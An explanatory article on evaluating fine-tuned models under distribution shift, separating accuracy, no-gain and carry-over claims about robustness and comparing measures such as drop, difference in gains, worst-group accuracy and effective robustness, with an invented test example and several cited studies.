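# Accurate but not robust: reading accuracy gains after fine-tuning against shock-scenario results from small test sets

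## What does it mean to call a fine-tuned model accurate but not robust?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing machine-learning model on data from one task or field. The developer starts with a base model, which has already learned from a large, general body of data, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A bank, for example, might fine-tune a language model on its loan files. The fine-tuned model often scores well above the base model on new examples of the same work. Critics sometimes reply that the model is accurate but not robust, by which they roughly mean that the improvement would disappear if conditions changed. They may well be right in a given case, but the phrase is vague, and its possible meanings require different evidence.

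Evaluators measure accuracy by testing the model on examples kept out of training, because a model could score well on its training examples just by memorising them. They usually get this held-out test set by splitting one body of data at random, so the test examples are new to the model but resemble the ones it learned from. *Ordinary cases* are test cases that come from the same kind of data as the fine-tuning set but were not used in training.

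A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a developer fitted a model to and the data people later test or use it on. Many shifts are mild. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), for instance, builds 192 pairs of matching and shifted datasets from real users' prompts. A shock is an abrupt shift, such as a market crash, a sudden change of government policy, or a model's first day in a new hospital with different patients and equipment. *Shock cases* are test cases in which conditions change abruptly from those in the fine-tuning data. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) gives a medical example of a harmful shift, in which a model diagnoses Covid and its patients come to include many more people with SARS. The model hasn't changed, but mistaking SARS for Covid, once a remote possibility, is now a realistic one. *Reliability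 in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, starts from the same worry that models with impressive accuracy under training conditions can fail in unexpected ways in real use.

The *evaluation cohort* is the whole group of cases that evaluators test the models on. A score measures performance on that cohort, and applies to other cases only as far as the cohort resembles them.

### An invented example

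As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluator tests a base model and its fine-tuned version on 120 cases, each with one right answer. Sixty are ordinary cases and sixty are shock cases.

| Invented test set | Cases | Base model right | Fine-tuned model right | Cases gained | Cases lost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 60 | 36 (60%) | 48 (80%) | 15 | 3 | +20 points |
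| Shock cases | 60 | 30 (50%) | 33 (55%) | 10 | 7 | +5 points |

A gained case is one that the base model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right; a lost case is the reverse. Both are called *discordant cases*. On the 60 ordinary cases, the fine-tuned model gained 15 and lost 3, a net gain of 12 cases, so its *accuracy gain* is 20 percentage points. On the 60 shock cases, it gained 10 and lost 7, a net gain of 3 cases, so its *shock gain* is 5 points. The *difference in gains* is the accuracy gain minus the shock gain, or 15 points.

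The columns of gained and lost cases show how often fine-tuning changed an answer from wrong to right or right to wrong, which the percentages don't show. It did so on 18 ordinary cases and 17 shock cases, so it altered the results about as often in both sets. The changes favoured the fine-tuned model five to one among the ordinary cases, but nearly cancelled out among the shock cases, leaving a net gain of three. Evaluators can estimate how uncertain a gain that small is with bootstrap intervals, which are ranges computed by redrawing the test cases many times.

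None of the sixty shock cases is an altered copy of one of the sixty ordinary cases. An evaluator can therefore compare the two models case by case within each set, but cannot pair a shock case with an ordinary one to measure the shock's effect.

### Three claims that "not robust" can make

Calling the fine-tuned model in the invented table "not robust" could be a *level claim*, meaning that the model's accuracy on shock cases is below what its use requires. The evidence for this is the fine-tuned model's score under shock, 33 out of 60, together with a required level. The claim doesn't depend on the base model's results or on the ordinary cases. The required level has to come from outside the test, from the consequences of a wrong answer or the performance of the procedure the model would replace. An accuracy of 55% might be welcome in forecasting which way a price will move during a crash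 and unacceptable in reading scans at a new hospital. Until someone states the required level, the claim has no definite content, however many cases the evaluator collects.

Another possible meaning is a *no-gain claim*: fine-tuning did not raise accuracy on shock cases. This is a claim about the training, and it needs both models' results on the same shock cases. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) supplies a formula for the quantity at issue, under the name *relative robustness*:

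τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f is the model without an intervention, f′ is the model with it, and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted data. The formula was meant for interventions intended to improve robustness. If fine-tuning is the intervention and the shock cases are the shifted data, τ is the shock gain, which is 55% minus 50% in the invented example.

The no-gain claim covers both unchanged and lower shock accuracy after training, which a practitioner would want to tell apart. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports lower scores after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. On MedCalc, a medical benchmark that the paper treats as a shift away from general mathematics, base models beat their instruction-tuned versions in most categories when the prompt contained no worked examples, and the gaps were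 widest among small models. The instruction-tuned models relied on worked examples to do well. Even a clear case of the no-gain claim therefore holds for one way of prompting and may not hold for another.

The remaining possibility is a *carry-over claim*, meaning that less of the improvement appears on shock cases than on ordinary ones. It requires all four accuracies because it compares two gains. Here, fine-tuning raises accuracy by 20 points on ordinary cases (60% to 80%) and by 5 on shock cases (50% to 55%), a difference of 15 points. Comparing the drops from ordinary to shock cases gives the same difference, since the fine-tuned model drops 25 points (80% to 55%) and the base model drops 10 (60% to 50%). The claim that less of the gain carried over is therefore arithmetically the same as the claim that fine-tuning widened the drop.

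Fine-tuning can improve a model both on familiar data and under shift, even when much of the benefit fails to carry over. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) describes a detector built by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The detector matches or beats specialised detectors when the test texts come from the same benchmark as the training texts. When it was trained on several benchmarks and tested on one that had been left out, it still did better than reference detectors without fine-tuning, but its performance was far below what it reaches on a benchmark it has trained on.

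Published definitions of robustness do not always separate the level of performance from the size of the drop. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, defines robustness as consistency between results on training data and on test data, and accepts that a model that does very badly on both still counts as robust. If we apply the same idea to the drop from ordinary to shock cases, the base model in the invented example is more robust than the fine-tuned one, even though it got three fewer shock cases right. This usage is coherent, but it would be little help to someone choosing between the two models just before a crash, who wants the model that will be right more often.

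### Four uses of "robust"

All of the claims above concern robustness under distribution shift, but researchers also use the word for other properties. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) says that different communities' understandings of it overlap only a little. Many papers also never define the term, and *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) observes that the reader often has to infer its meaning from the experiment.

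Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep performing while somebody tampers with the input to cause errors, for example by changing the pixels of an image too slightly for a person to notice. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, defines it in about these terms. An attacker designs inputs around a particular model's weaknesses, but a market crash isn't designed that way, so a good result on shock cases is poor evidence of how a model will handle attacks, and vice versa. The distinction is not absolute, because *Machine Learning and Knowledge* counts data altered by interested parties to manipulate a model's output as a kind of distribution shift.

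A result can also be robust *under resampling*, meaning it stays about the same when the evaluator redraws the test cases. In *MedSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of 216 tasks in clinical software, the section on "statistical robustness" consists of bootstrap intervals; the best model completes 43.5% of the tasks, with an interval from 36.9% to 50.0%. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts the outcome of fine-tuning before training begins, also discusses the robustness of its findings under resampling. Robustness in this sense is a property of a score. Every redrawn case comes from the same test set, so if that set contains no crash, no redraw will contain one.

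Finally, researchers call a conclusion robust when it holds under other reasonable analysis choices. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the "robustness analysis" for multiple-choice tasks is a second way of scoring the answers. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) uses the heading for two checks, one with five different random seeds and one with a different language model as the judge of answer quality. The seeds made little difference, but the new judge reversed the order of two models in one of the prompting conditions. These checks matter because an arbitrary choice can change a score as much as a real improvement does. For example, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) found that a small language model favoured whichever option came first by 10.6 percentage points of its answers. However, these checks test the evaluation,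 and a conclusion can pass all of them even if the model was never tested on a shock case.

*MedReaMM* (2026), a test of clinical diagnosis, uses "robustness" in two senses in the same appendix. Its "Robustness Analysis" includes both bootstrap intervals from 5,000 redraws and a comparison of three differently worded prompts.

### How the uses run together

These papers all use "robust" acceptably, but readers go wrong when they apply a finding about one sense of the word to another, and a fine-tuning study makes that mistake easy. In *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 to answer questions from an engineering course. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The team randomly split 360 questions with reference answers,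 balanced by topic and question type, into 270 for training, 36 for validation (choosing among versions of the model) and 54 for testing. They then resampled the 54 test questions 10,000 times and called this a "bootstrap robustness analysis". For the larger model in its strongest setting, ROUGE-L, which measures textual overlap with the reference answer, rose by 0.087, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.104.

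The whole interval lies above zero, so a few lucky questions probably do not explain the gain. Lu and colleagues limit their conclusions to textual similarity and format, and state explicitly that these do not establish correct reasoning. But the test questions come from the same pool as the training questions. In terms of the invented example, the study has an ordinary row but no shock row. It tests whether the gain holds up under resampling, not under a shift in the questions, so someone who only skims the section headings could wrongly conclude that the fine-tuned model has passed a robustness test.

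In *ChronoLLM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer robustness from accuracy. They fine-tuned language models to write scripts for PyChrono, a physics simulator. Their fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini had the highest success rate of all the models they compared, about 85%, and the chart's caption takes this as a sign of "superior robustness and accuracy". A success rate on one test set can support the claim of accuracy, but robustness to distribution shift has to be tested outside the training distribution. Wang and colleagues write that it is hard to say categorically whether a test meets this condition for large pretrained models. They conclude that theirs does not, because they built the fine-tuning data from the same public sources as the benchmark and some overlap was inevitable. The 85% is therefore at best a result on ordinary cases, and the overlap leaves some doubt about even that. A page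 later, they list "lack of robustness" as a limitation. This need not conflict with the caption, because here they mean robustness to adversarial and rare inputs.

A language model's general training data may well include accounts of the 2008 crash, so it may be impossible to guarantee that a shock case is new relative to everything the model was trained on. The definition of shock cases avoids this problem by requiring only that the abrupt change be absent from the fine-tuning data, which the evaluator can inspect.

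A later paper from the team, also titled *ChronoLLM* (Wang, Negrut and colleagues, 2025), uses "robust" in another sense. It describes full fine-tuning as "more robust" than LoRA, meaning less sensitive to the developer's choice of training settings. The paper also reports a result that changes direction with the scoring method. Fine-tuning raised the score a judging model gave GPT-4o-mini from 41.8 to 68.0 when the scoring drew on both reference code and documentation, but lowered it from 43.2 to 38.0 when the scoring drew on documentation alone. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, so the scores are dated, but papers from 2026 still use similar wording.

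The later paper makes a bolder argument about distribution shift. It grants that its two worked demonstrations might count as in-distribution, but argues that this hardly matters, because users do not care where their request falls relative to the training data and even a good first draft is a gain. This argument is fair for a tool whose user reads, runs and corrects each script, but much weaker when nobody will correct the output in time, such as when a model sets prices during a crash or sorts patients in a hospital where it has never been used.

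## How is robustness measured separately from accuracy?

An evaluator who has tested both models in the invented example has four scores, an ordinary and a shock accuracy for each model. The evaluator can measure robustness from these scores in several sensible ways, which do not all rank the same model as more robust. In the formulas below, acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary cases, acc₂ is accuracy on shock cases, f is the base model and f′ is its fine-tuned version.

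### Measures that need only the four scores

*Accuracy under shock* is acc₂, which is 50% for the base model and 55% for the fine-tuned one. It is what matters to someone choosing a model to use in a crash, but it is a poor measure of robustness, because a model that is better at the task in general will usually do better on the shock cases too. Taori, Dave and colleagues illustrate this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate after the shift, but they would rather call A the robust one, because its accuracy fell by 5 points and B's fell by 14.

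The *drop*, acc₁ − acc₂, measures how much accuracy is lost. The *share retained*, acc₂ / acc₁, measures the proportion that remains, so a fall from 20% to 10% counts as worse than a fall from 90% to 80%.

| Measure (invented example) | Formula | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under shock | acc₂ | 50% | 55% | Fine-tuned |
| Drop | acc₁ − acc₂ | 10 points | 25 points | Base |
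| Share retained | acc₂ / acc₁ | 0.83 | 0.69 | Base |

A model that does equally badly on both test sets looks perfectly robust whether robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy or by the share of accuracy retained, so these measures aren't enough to choose a model.

The share retained also includes answers that were correct by luck. If every invented case had two options, guessing would score about 50%. The base model would then score 10 points above guessing on ordinary cases and no better than guessing on shock cases, so it would keep none of its advantage over guessing. The fine-tuned model would keep 5 of its 30 points, or about 17%, and the ranking in the table would reverse.

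A large drop may also mean only that the shock cases are harder. To separate difficulty from a lack of robustness, Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use two measures. The *source drop* is the usual one, a model's score on its own domain minus its score on the new domain. The *target drop* is the score of a model trained on the new domain minus the original model's score there. In their thought experiment, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of two other domains, B and C. A model trained on B scores only 80 on B, so 10 of the 15 lost points reflect B's difficulty and 5 reflect a failure to transfer. A model trained on C scores only 70 on C, which is 5 points below the model trained on A, so it would be odd to call the latter's drop on C a lack of robustness. Across more than 14,000 domain shifts, Calderon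 and colleagues found that a harder target domain often explained a large source drop.

To split the fine-tuned model's 25-point drop in the same way, the evaluator would have to fine-tune another copy of the base model on shock data. If that copy scored 65% on the shock cases, 15 of the points would come from difficulty and 10 from poor transfer. Past shocks rarely provide enough data to do this, and the next shock may not resemble them.

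The *difference in gains* gets round part of the problem without any new training:

D = [acc₁(f′) − acc₁(f)] − [acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)]

For the invented pair, D is the 15 points already given. Both models are tested on the same shock cases, so if the extra difficulty lowers both scores by the same number of points, its effect cancels out. But hard cases might lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the strong model has more right answers to lose. Some of the 15 points would then be due to difficulty.

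### Worst-group accuracy

All of these measures pool the shock cases, and a pooled score can hide one kind of shock that the model handles very badly. *Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on whichever group of cases it does worst on:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of acc_g

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) forms its groups by combining the correct label with a spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on it. In loan files this might be the branch that handled the application. Models often rely on such features, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) warns that average accuracy can then look high while accuracy on some subgroups is unacceptable. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives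 a clear example from Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a clue to the label. Standard methods kept high accuracy when the usual link between colour and label held but did badly when it was reversed, and an average over the settings would have obscured the failure.

If the ordinary and shock cases are the only two groups, worst-group accuracy in the invented example is the same as accuracy under shock, 50% and 55%. Dividing the shock cases by kind would be more useful, but sixty cases are too few to divide reliably. With six kinds of ten cases each, a model whose true accuracy was 55% on every kind would still have a 48% chance of scoring 30% or lower on at least one. Small groups can also make a model look better than it is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that when a minority group has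 only two examples, a long search over training settings may turn up a model that gets both right by luck.

### Effective robustness

The drop implies that a robust model should lose nothing under shift, and the difference in gains implies that a shock gain should match the ordinary gain point for point. Both standards are arbitrary. Taori and colleagues proposed finding the standard in data. *Effective robustness* is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts, judged against a trend across many models. The calculation has four steps:

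1. Collect many models for the same task, from weak to strong, that nobody has specially trained to be robust. Score each on an ordinary test set and on a shifted one.
2. Plot every model as a point, with ordinary accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. Stretch both axes with the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), or with the similar probit, Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution.
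3. Fit a straight line, then convert it back to percentages. This gives β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model whose ordinary accuracy is x.
4. Subtract that expectation from the model's actual shifted accuracy. The remainder, or residual, is its effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The stretching matters because accuracy must stay between 0% and 100%, and a straight line in raw percentages eventually leaves that range. The logit of an accuracy p is also called its *log-odds*, since it is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), the odds of a right answer.

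Taori and colleagues applied the method to 204 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark, and fitted the line to the 78 models with no robustness training. For ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by nearly the same procedure as the original, the line accounted for almost all the variation between models. Few models were above the line. The main exceptions were trained on far more data than the usual training set, and even the best of these in the high-accuracy range had an effective robustness of only about 2 points. For comparison, one answer in a sixty-case test set changes accuracy by 1.7 points.

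Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, widened the search to more than 3,000 trained models, including neural networks and old methods such as nearest neighbours. When they plotted the models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data, the points fell close to a line for several kinds of shift, from fog added to images to satellite photographs taken in later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of ordinary training data moved it along the line but not off it. Shifted accuracy was therefore highly predictable from ordinary accuracy, though generally lower.

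A simplified model in the same paper helps to explain why a straight line might appear on probit axes. In the model, two classes of examples form round clouds of points, each with spread σ, and a classifier draws a flat boundary midway between them. If the centre of each cloud is at distance s from the boundary, accuracy is Φ(s/σ) and its probit is s/σ. If a shift multiplies the distance by α and the spread by γ, the probit of shifted accuracy becomes (α/γ) × (s/σ) for every such classifier, so they all fall on one line with slope α/γ. The shift may also push the clouds in a random direction, but with many dimensions this hardly changes the line.

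The derivation requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the models. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the models can break the pattern, and so can pretraining data that contains information about the shift. A language model pretrained on text about the 2008 crash might be an example of the second case.

### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The most worrying one for a hospital is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the shifted cases come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ordinary accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Ordinary accuracy was almost useless for predicting accuracy at the new hospital, so a residual from a line fitted to these results would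 mean very little.

How evaluators choose the shifted cases can also bend the line. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one model, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on these images, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models, so they had to fit separate lines to the two groups.

A language model's robustness at a given accuracy can also depend on whether it was fine-tuned. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models. They used questions about Wikipedia articles from a dataset called SQuAD as the ordinary cases and 15 other datasets as the shifted cases. At the same SQuAD accuracy, models that worked from a prompt, with no further training, did clearly better on the shifted cases than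 fully fine-tuned models. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that learned from examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets.

A base model that answers from a prompt and its fine-tuned version may belong to different trends. The base model would have high effective robustness relative to the fine-tuned trend, but might have none relative to other prompted models. Awadalla and colleagues also averaged the shifted scores over all 15 datasets, so the individual datasets may not each show as clear a trend as the average does. Similarly, a clear trend across a set of shock cases that mixes crashes with policy changes may not hold for each type of shock.

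Those models date from 2022 or earlier, and later work has found more serious exceptions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified conditions under which the line slopes downwards, so models with better ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. In one experiment, they fine-tuned over 400 image classifiers on satellite photographs in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. They also randomly corrupted labels with probability one half. Among models that had completely memorised this corrupted training set, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. The usual upward trend returned with clean labels, and a weaker upward trend remained when models did not fully memorise the corrupted labels.

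Sanyal and colleagues argue that a model can fit a wrong label only by relying on irrelevant details of the example. These details do little harm on ordinary data, but a shift that changes many of them at once can make right answers wrong. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that, under certain conditions, a shift does this to a right answer with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses and how heavily it relies on them. More data may not help, because at a fixed error rate a bigger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. This risk matters for a bank with badly labelled loan files, especially if the bank keeps training until the model reproduces every label.

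### Why two models cannot supply the line

If the evaluator in the invented example fitted a straight trend line to only the base and fine-tuned models, the line would pass exactly through both points, and both models would have an effective robustness of zero whatever their scores.

Suppose the evaluator instead treats the base model as typical, draws the line through its point and guesses the slope. On logit axes, a slope of 1 predicts that a model with 80% ordinary accuracy will get 73% of the shock cases right. The fine-tuned model got 55%, so its effective robustness would be −18 points. With a slope of 0.5, the prediction is 62% and effective robustness would be −7 points. With a slope of about 0.2, the prediction is 55% and the shortfall disappears. The two models' results give no reason to prefer any one of these slopes.

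Miller and colleagues based each of their main trends on at least 39 models. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, add that the models must range from low to high accuracy. An evaluator can't reuse a published trend line, because each line applies only to its own pair of test sets. Running several dozen openly available models through the 120 invented cases would produce a new line, and might take less work than finding more shock cases. But each model's point would be uncertain, because both of its scores would come from only sixty cases, and prompted and fine-tuned models would need separate lines.

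Most small evaluations will have to fall back on the difference in gains. This is in effect a residual from an assumed line that runs through the base model's scores and, on plain percentage axes, rises one point in shock accuracy for every point of ordinary accuracy. The base model scored 50% on shock cases and fine-tuning added 20 points on ordinary ones, so the assumed line predicts 70%. The fine-tuned model scored 55%, which is 15 points short. The gain therefore did not fully carry over in the test, but this does not show that the fine-tuned model is less robust than is normal for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, because such models might typically score well below 70% too.

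An evaluator who has two ways of fine-tuning the same model can compare them without a line, by picking versions with equal ordinary accuracy and testing both under shift. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* for standard fine-tuning and a two-stage variant. When both had 97.2% ordinary accuracy, the variant scored 90.2% on shifted images and the standard method 81.8%. This kind of comparison would not help with the invented pair, whose ordinary accuracies are 20 points apart.

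### Better residuals from worse models

A model can raise its effective robustness just by doing worse on ordinary data. Kumar and colleagues make this objection themselves, even though the measure favours their method. If two models have the same shifted accuracy, the line predicts lower shifted accuracy for the one with lower ordinary accuracy. That model therefore has the higher residual, even though it is clearly worse.

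The difference in gains has the same defect. Suppose fine-tuning had left the invented model at 36 right answers on ordinary cases instead of raising it to 48, while the shock score still rose from 30 to 33. This model would score the same under shock as the original fine-tuned one and 20 points lower on ordinary cases, but it would look more robust because the difference in gains would be −5 points instead of 15.

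Taori and colleagues anticipated this difficulty and required that a useful intervention also improve relative robustness, which for fine-tuning is the shock gain. On one test built from video frames, models trained to resist adversarial tampering had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so the training had made them less accurate on the frames where they appeared robust. Conversely, Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained image models gradually lost effective robustness late in fine-tuning while both their ordinary and their shifted accuracy rose, so a drop in effective robustness does not prove that a model has become less accurate on either test.

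Residuals also become unreliable as ordinary accuracy approaches 100%. On a 60-case test, going from 36 to 37 right answers moves a model 0.07 along the logit axis, while going from 58 to 59 moves it 0.71. A perfect score has no finite position on the axis. With a trend of slope 1, going from 58 to 59 by getting one more case right, even one that has nothing to do with shocks, could raise the expected shifted accuracy by up to 18 points and lower the model's effective robustness by the same amount.

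### Percentage points or log-odds

The choice of scale also affects the simpler measures. In log-odds, the invented fine-tuned model gained 0.98 on ordinary cases (from 60% to 80%) and 0.20 on shock cases (from 50% to 55%). The ordinary gain is larger in both percentage points and log-odds, so an evaluator would observe a shortfall in carry-over on either scale.

Whether a gain seems to carry over to shock scenarios can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose fine-tuning had raised the ordinary score from 54 to 58 out of 60 and the shock score from 30 to 36. In percentage points, the shock gain is larger, 10 against 6.7, and the improvement seems to have carried over in full. In log-odds, the ordinary gain is larger, 1.17 against 0.41, and much of the improvement seems to have been lost. The two scales disagree because log-odds give far more weight to the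 last few errors. Going from 90% to 97% removes two-thirds of a model's mistakes, while going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth.

Percentage points suit someone who has to deal with the consequences of each wrong answer, because they correspond directly to the number of mistakes. Log-odds are usually better for comparing models with very different accuracies, because a gain of a few points may be easy for one model and nearly impossible for another. An evaluator can defend either choice, as long as they make it before seeing the results.

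## What can a set of shock scenarios show?

A score of 33 out of 60 on shock cases is hard to interpret without knowing what the cases contain. Evaluators usually get these cases by holding out records from a past crisis, collecting cases from another site or instrument, or having a person or a language model write or edit scenarios.

| Source of shock cases | What the cases represent | How evaluators know the right answer | Why few cases may be independent |
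|---|---|---|---|
| Past events held out by date | Shocks that really happened | From the recorded outcome | Many records come from a handful of events |
| Another site or instrument | One particular change of people, equipment or procedure | From local experts or measurements, perhaps under a different definition | All the cases share one site |
| Written or edited scenarios | Shocks that a designer imagined | From the rule that built the case, or not at all | Many cases come from a few templates or documents |

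Past events are the most realistic source of shock scenarios, but there are few of them. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2026) pools market data from three periods of stress: the global financial crisis (460 trading days), the Covid crash of 2020 (72 days) and the inflation shock of 2022 (209 days). The pooled data cover 741 days but only three shocks. Missing data can reduce the number further. One fund in the study began trading only in October 2015, so an analysis limited to days with a price for every fund keeps 281 days and loses the financial crisis. The evaluator also has to split the data by date, because a random split would put some days from each shock into the training set.

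Data from another site have real outcomes too, but they're useful only if they measure the same thing. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) recommends a representative sample of the population the model is meant for, with the same variables and outcome definition as the development data. Even when a new hospital's data meet these conditions, a thousand of its scans represent only one new hospital. They can give a precise score there but leave the score at the next hospital almost unknown.

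Written scenarios take little effort to produce and can cover shocks that have never happened. Their weakness is that someone has to decide what the shock looks like and what the right answer is.

### How much a written scenario owes to its prompt

For the main experiment, in August 2026, Soleimani asked GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI language model, to write severe but coherent economic scenarios for the last quarter of 2027. The design combined the seven G7 countries, 30 prompt templates and four configurations (with or without retrieved profiles of similar countries, and with or without recent news headlines), for a total of 840 intended scenarios. Each one had to include figures for growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, and a written explanation. Automatic checks accepted 838 of them. The checks look for valid format and internal consistency, so this high rate isn't evidence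 of realism, and Soleimani doesn't claim that an economist would find the scenarios plausible.

Each template described a shock from one of three severity tiers (contained, severe or systemic) and suggested a range for the loss of growth. The model then had to classify its own explanation by tier. In 99.6% of cases it chose the usual tier for that template, and 29 of the 30 templates had no exceptions. The model's declared severity therefore gave almost no information beyond which template was used. Its estimates of lost growth also followed the prompt, averaging within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of the suggested range for each tier, despite an instruction not to default to the middle.

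When Soleimani removed the suggested ranges, the average loss of growth relative to an official forecast shrank from 3.85 to 2.20 percentage points, and the scenarios became much more alike. The model still labelled 95% of them severe. An evaluator who asked for severe shocks and trusted the label would have got fairly mild recessions.

The explanations were not a reliable guide to severity either. Soleimani had a second language model rate how severe each explanation sounded, and the ratings correlated at only −0.12 with the change in growth (a strong match would be close to −1). Nobody had checked the ratings against economists' judgements, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the ratings. Still, the weak correlation is a reason to be careful about choosing shock cases by how dramatic they sound.

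Fixing severity in the prompt is acceptable, since bank regulators also prescribe how severe a stress test should be. But the 838 scenarios are variations on 30 ideas about what might go wrong, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a sample of possible crises. The ten scenarios with the worst simulated losses all came from a single template about financial contagion from emerging markets. The scenarios also don't include correct responses, so someone would have to decide on one for each before using them to score a model.

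### When several things change at once

Shock cases from another hospital avoid these problems but often differ from the training data in several ways at once. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five standard classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease. The data came from 400 patients at a hospital in India, 61 of whom were the internal test set. The shock cases were 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. About 62.5% of the Indian patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% (23 of 97) in Boston. The Boston data also lacked seven of the models' 24 inputs, including appetite and several urine findings, so Eniolade filled in each one with its typical value in the training data.

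The study measures discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model's scores separate patients with the disease from those without it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is no better than chance. Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match actual rates. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two after sorting the predictions into bins, so 0 is perfect.

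| Model | AUROC, internal | AUROC, stress | ECE, internal | ECE, stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.485 (0.35 to 0.62) | 0.022 (0.002 to 0.050) | 0.761 (0.673 to 0.844) |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.507 (0.37 to 0.64) | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.000) | 0.753 (0.660 to 0.835) |
| XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.579 (0.44 to 0.72) | 0.007 (0.000 to 0.021) | 0.680 (0.594 to 0.777) |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.483 (0.35 to 0.62) | 0.015 (0.000 to 0.037) | 0.755 (0.667 to 0.837) |
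| Naive Bayes | 1.00 | 0.477 (0.34 to 0.61) | 0.016 (0.000 to 0.049) | 0.753 (0.660 to 0.835) |

The ECE intervals are Eniolade's 95% bootstrap intervals. The paper gives none for AUROC, so the table uses approximate 95% intervals from a standard formula based on the numbers of patients with and without the disease. A bootstrap interval for the internal AUROC would run from 1.00 to 1.00, because a model that separates the patients perfectly also separates every resample of them perfectly. The true value is still uncertain. The random forest classified all 61 internal patients correctly, but an exact binomial interval for its accuracy runs from 94% to 100%.

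The stress cohort is small, but the fall is far too large to be due to chance, since even the highest upper limit for AUROC under stress is 0.72. The uncertainty in the kidney study is about what caused the fall, not about the shock result itself as in the invented example.

The difference in prevalence cannot explain the fall in AUROC. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, points out that AUROC compares the scores of patients with and without a disease, so it stays the same if only the proportions of the two groups change. Calibration does change, and Eniolade calls prevalence the most direct driver of the high calibration error. But prevalence alone can account for at most about half of an ECE of 0.76. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at a prevalence of 62.5%, and then only prevalence changes. The worst case is a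 model that can't tell patients apart and gives everyone a probability of 62.5%. In Boston its error would be 62.5 − 23.7 = 38.8 points, or an ECE of 0.39. A model that separates patients better would have a smaller error, because it already gives low probabilities to most healthy patients.

Accuracy, the measure in the invented example, depends more on prevalence than AUROC does. Before recalibration, the logistic regression detected the disease in every internal patient who had it but correctly ruled it out in only 39% of those who didn't, for an accuracy of 77%. If both rates had stayed the same in Boston, where 23.7% of patients had the disease, its accuracy would have been 0.237 × 100% + 0.763 × 39%, or about 54%, a drop of 23 points.

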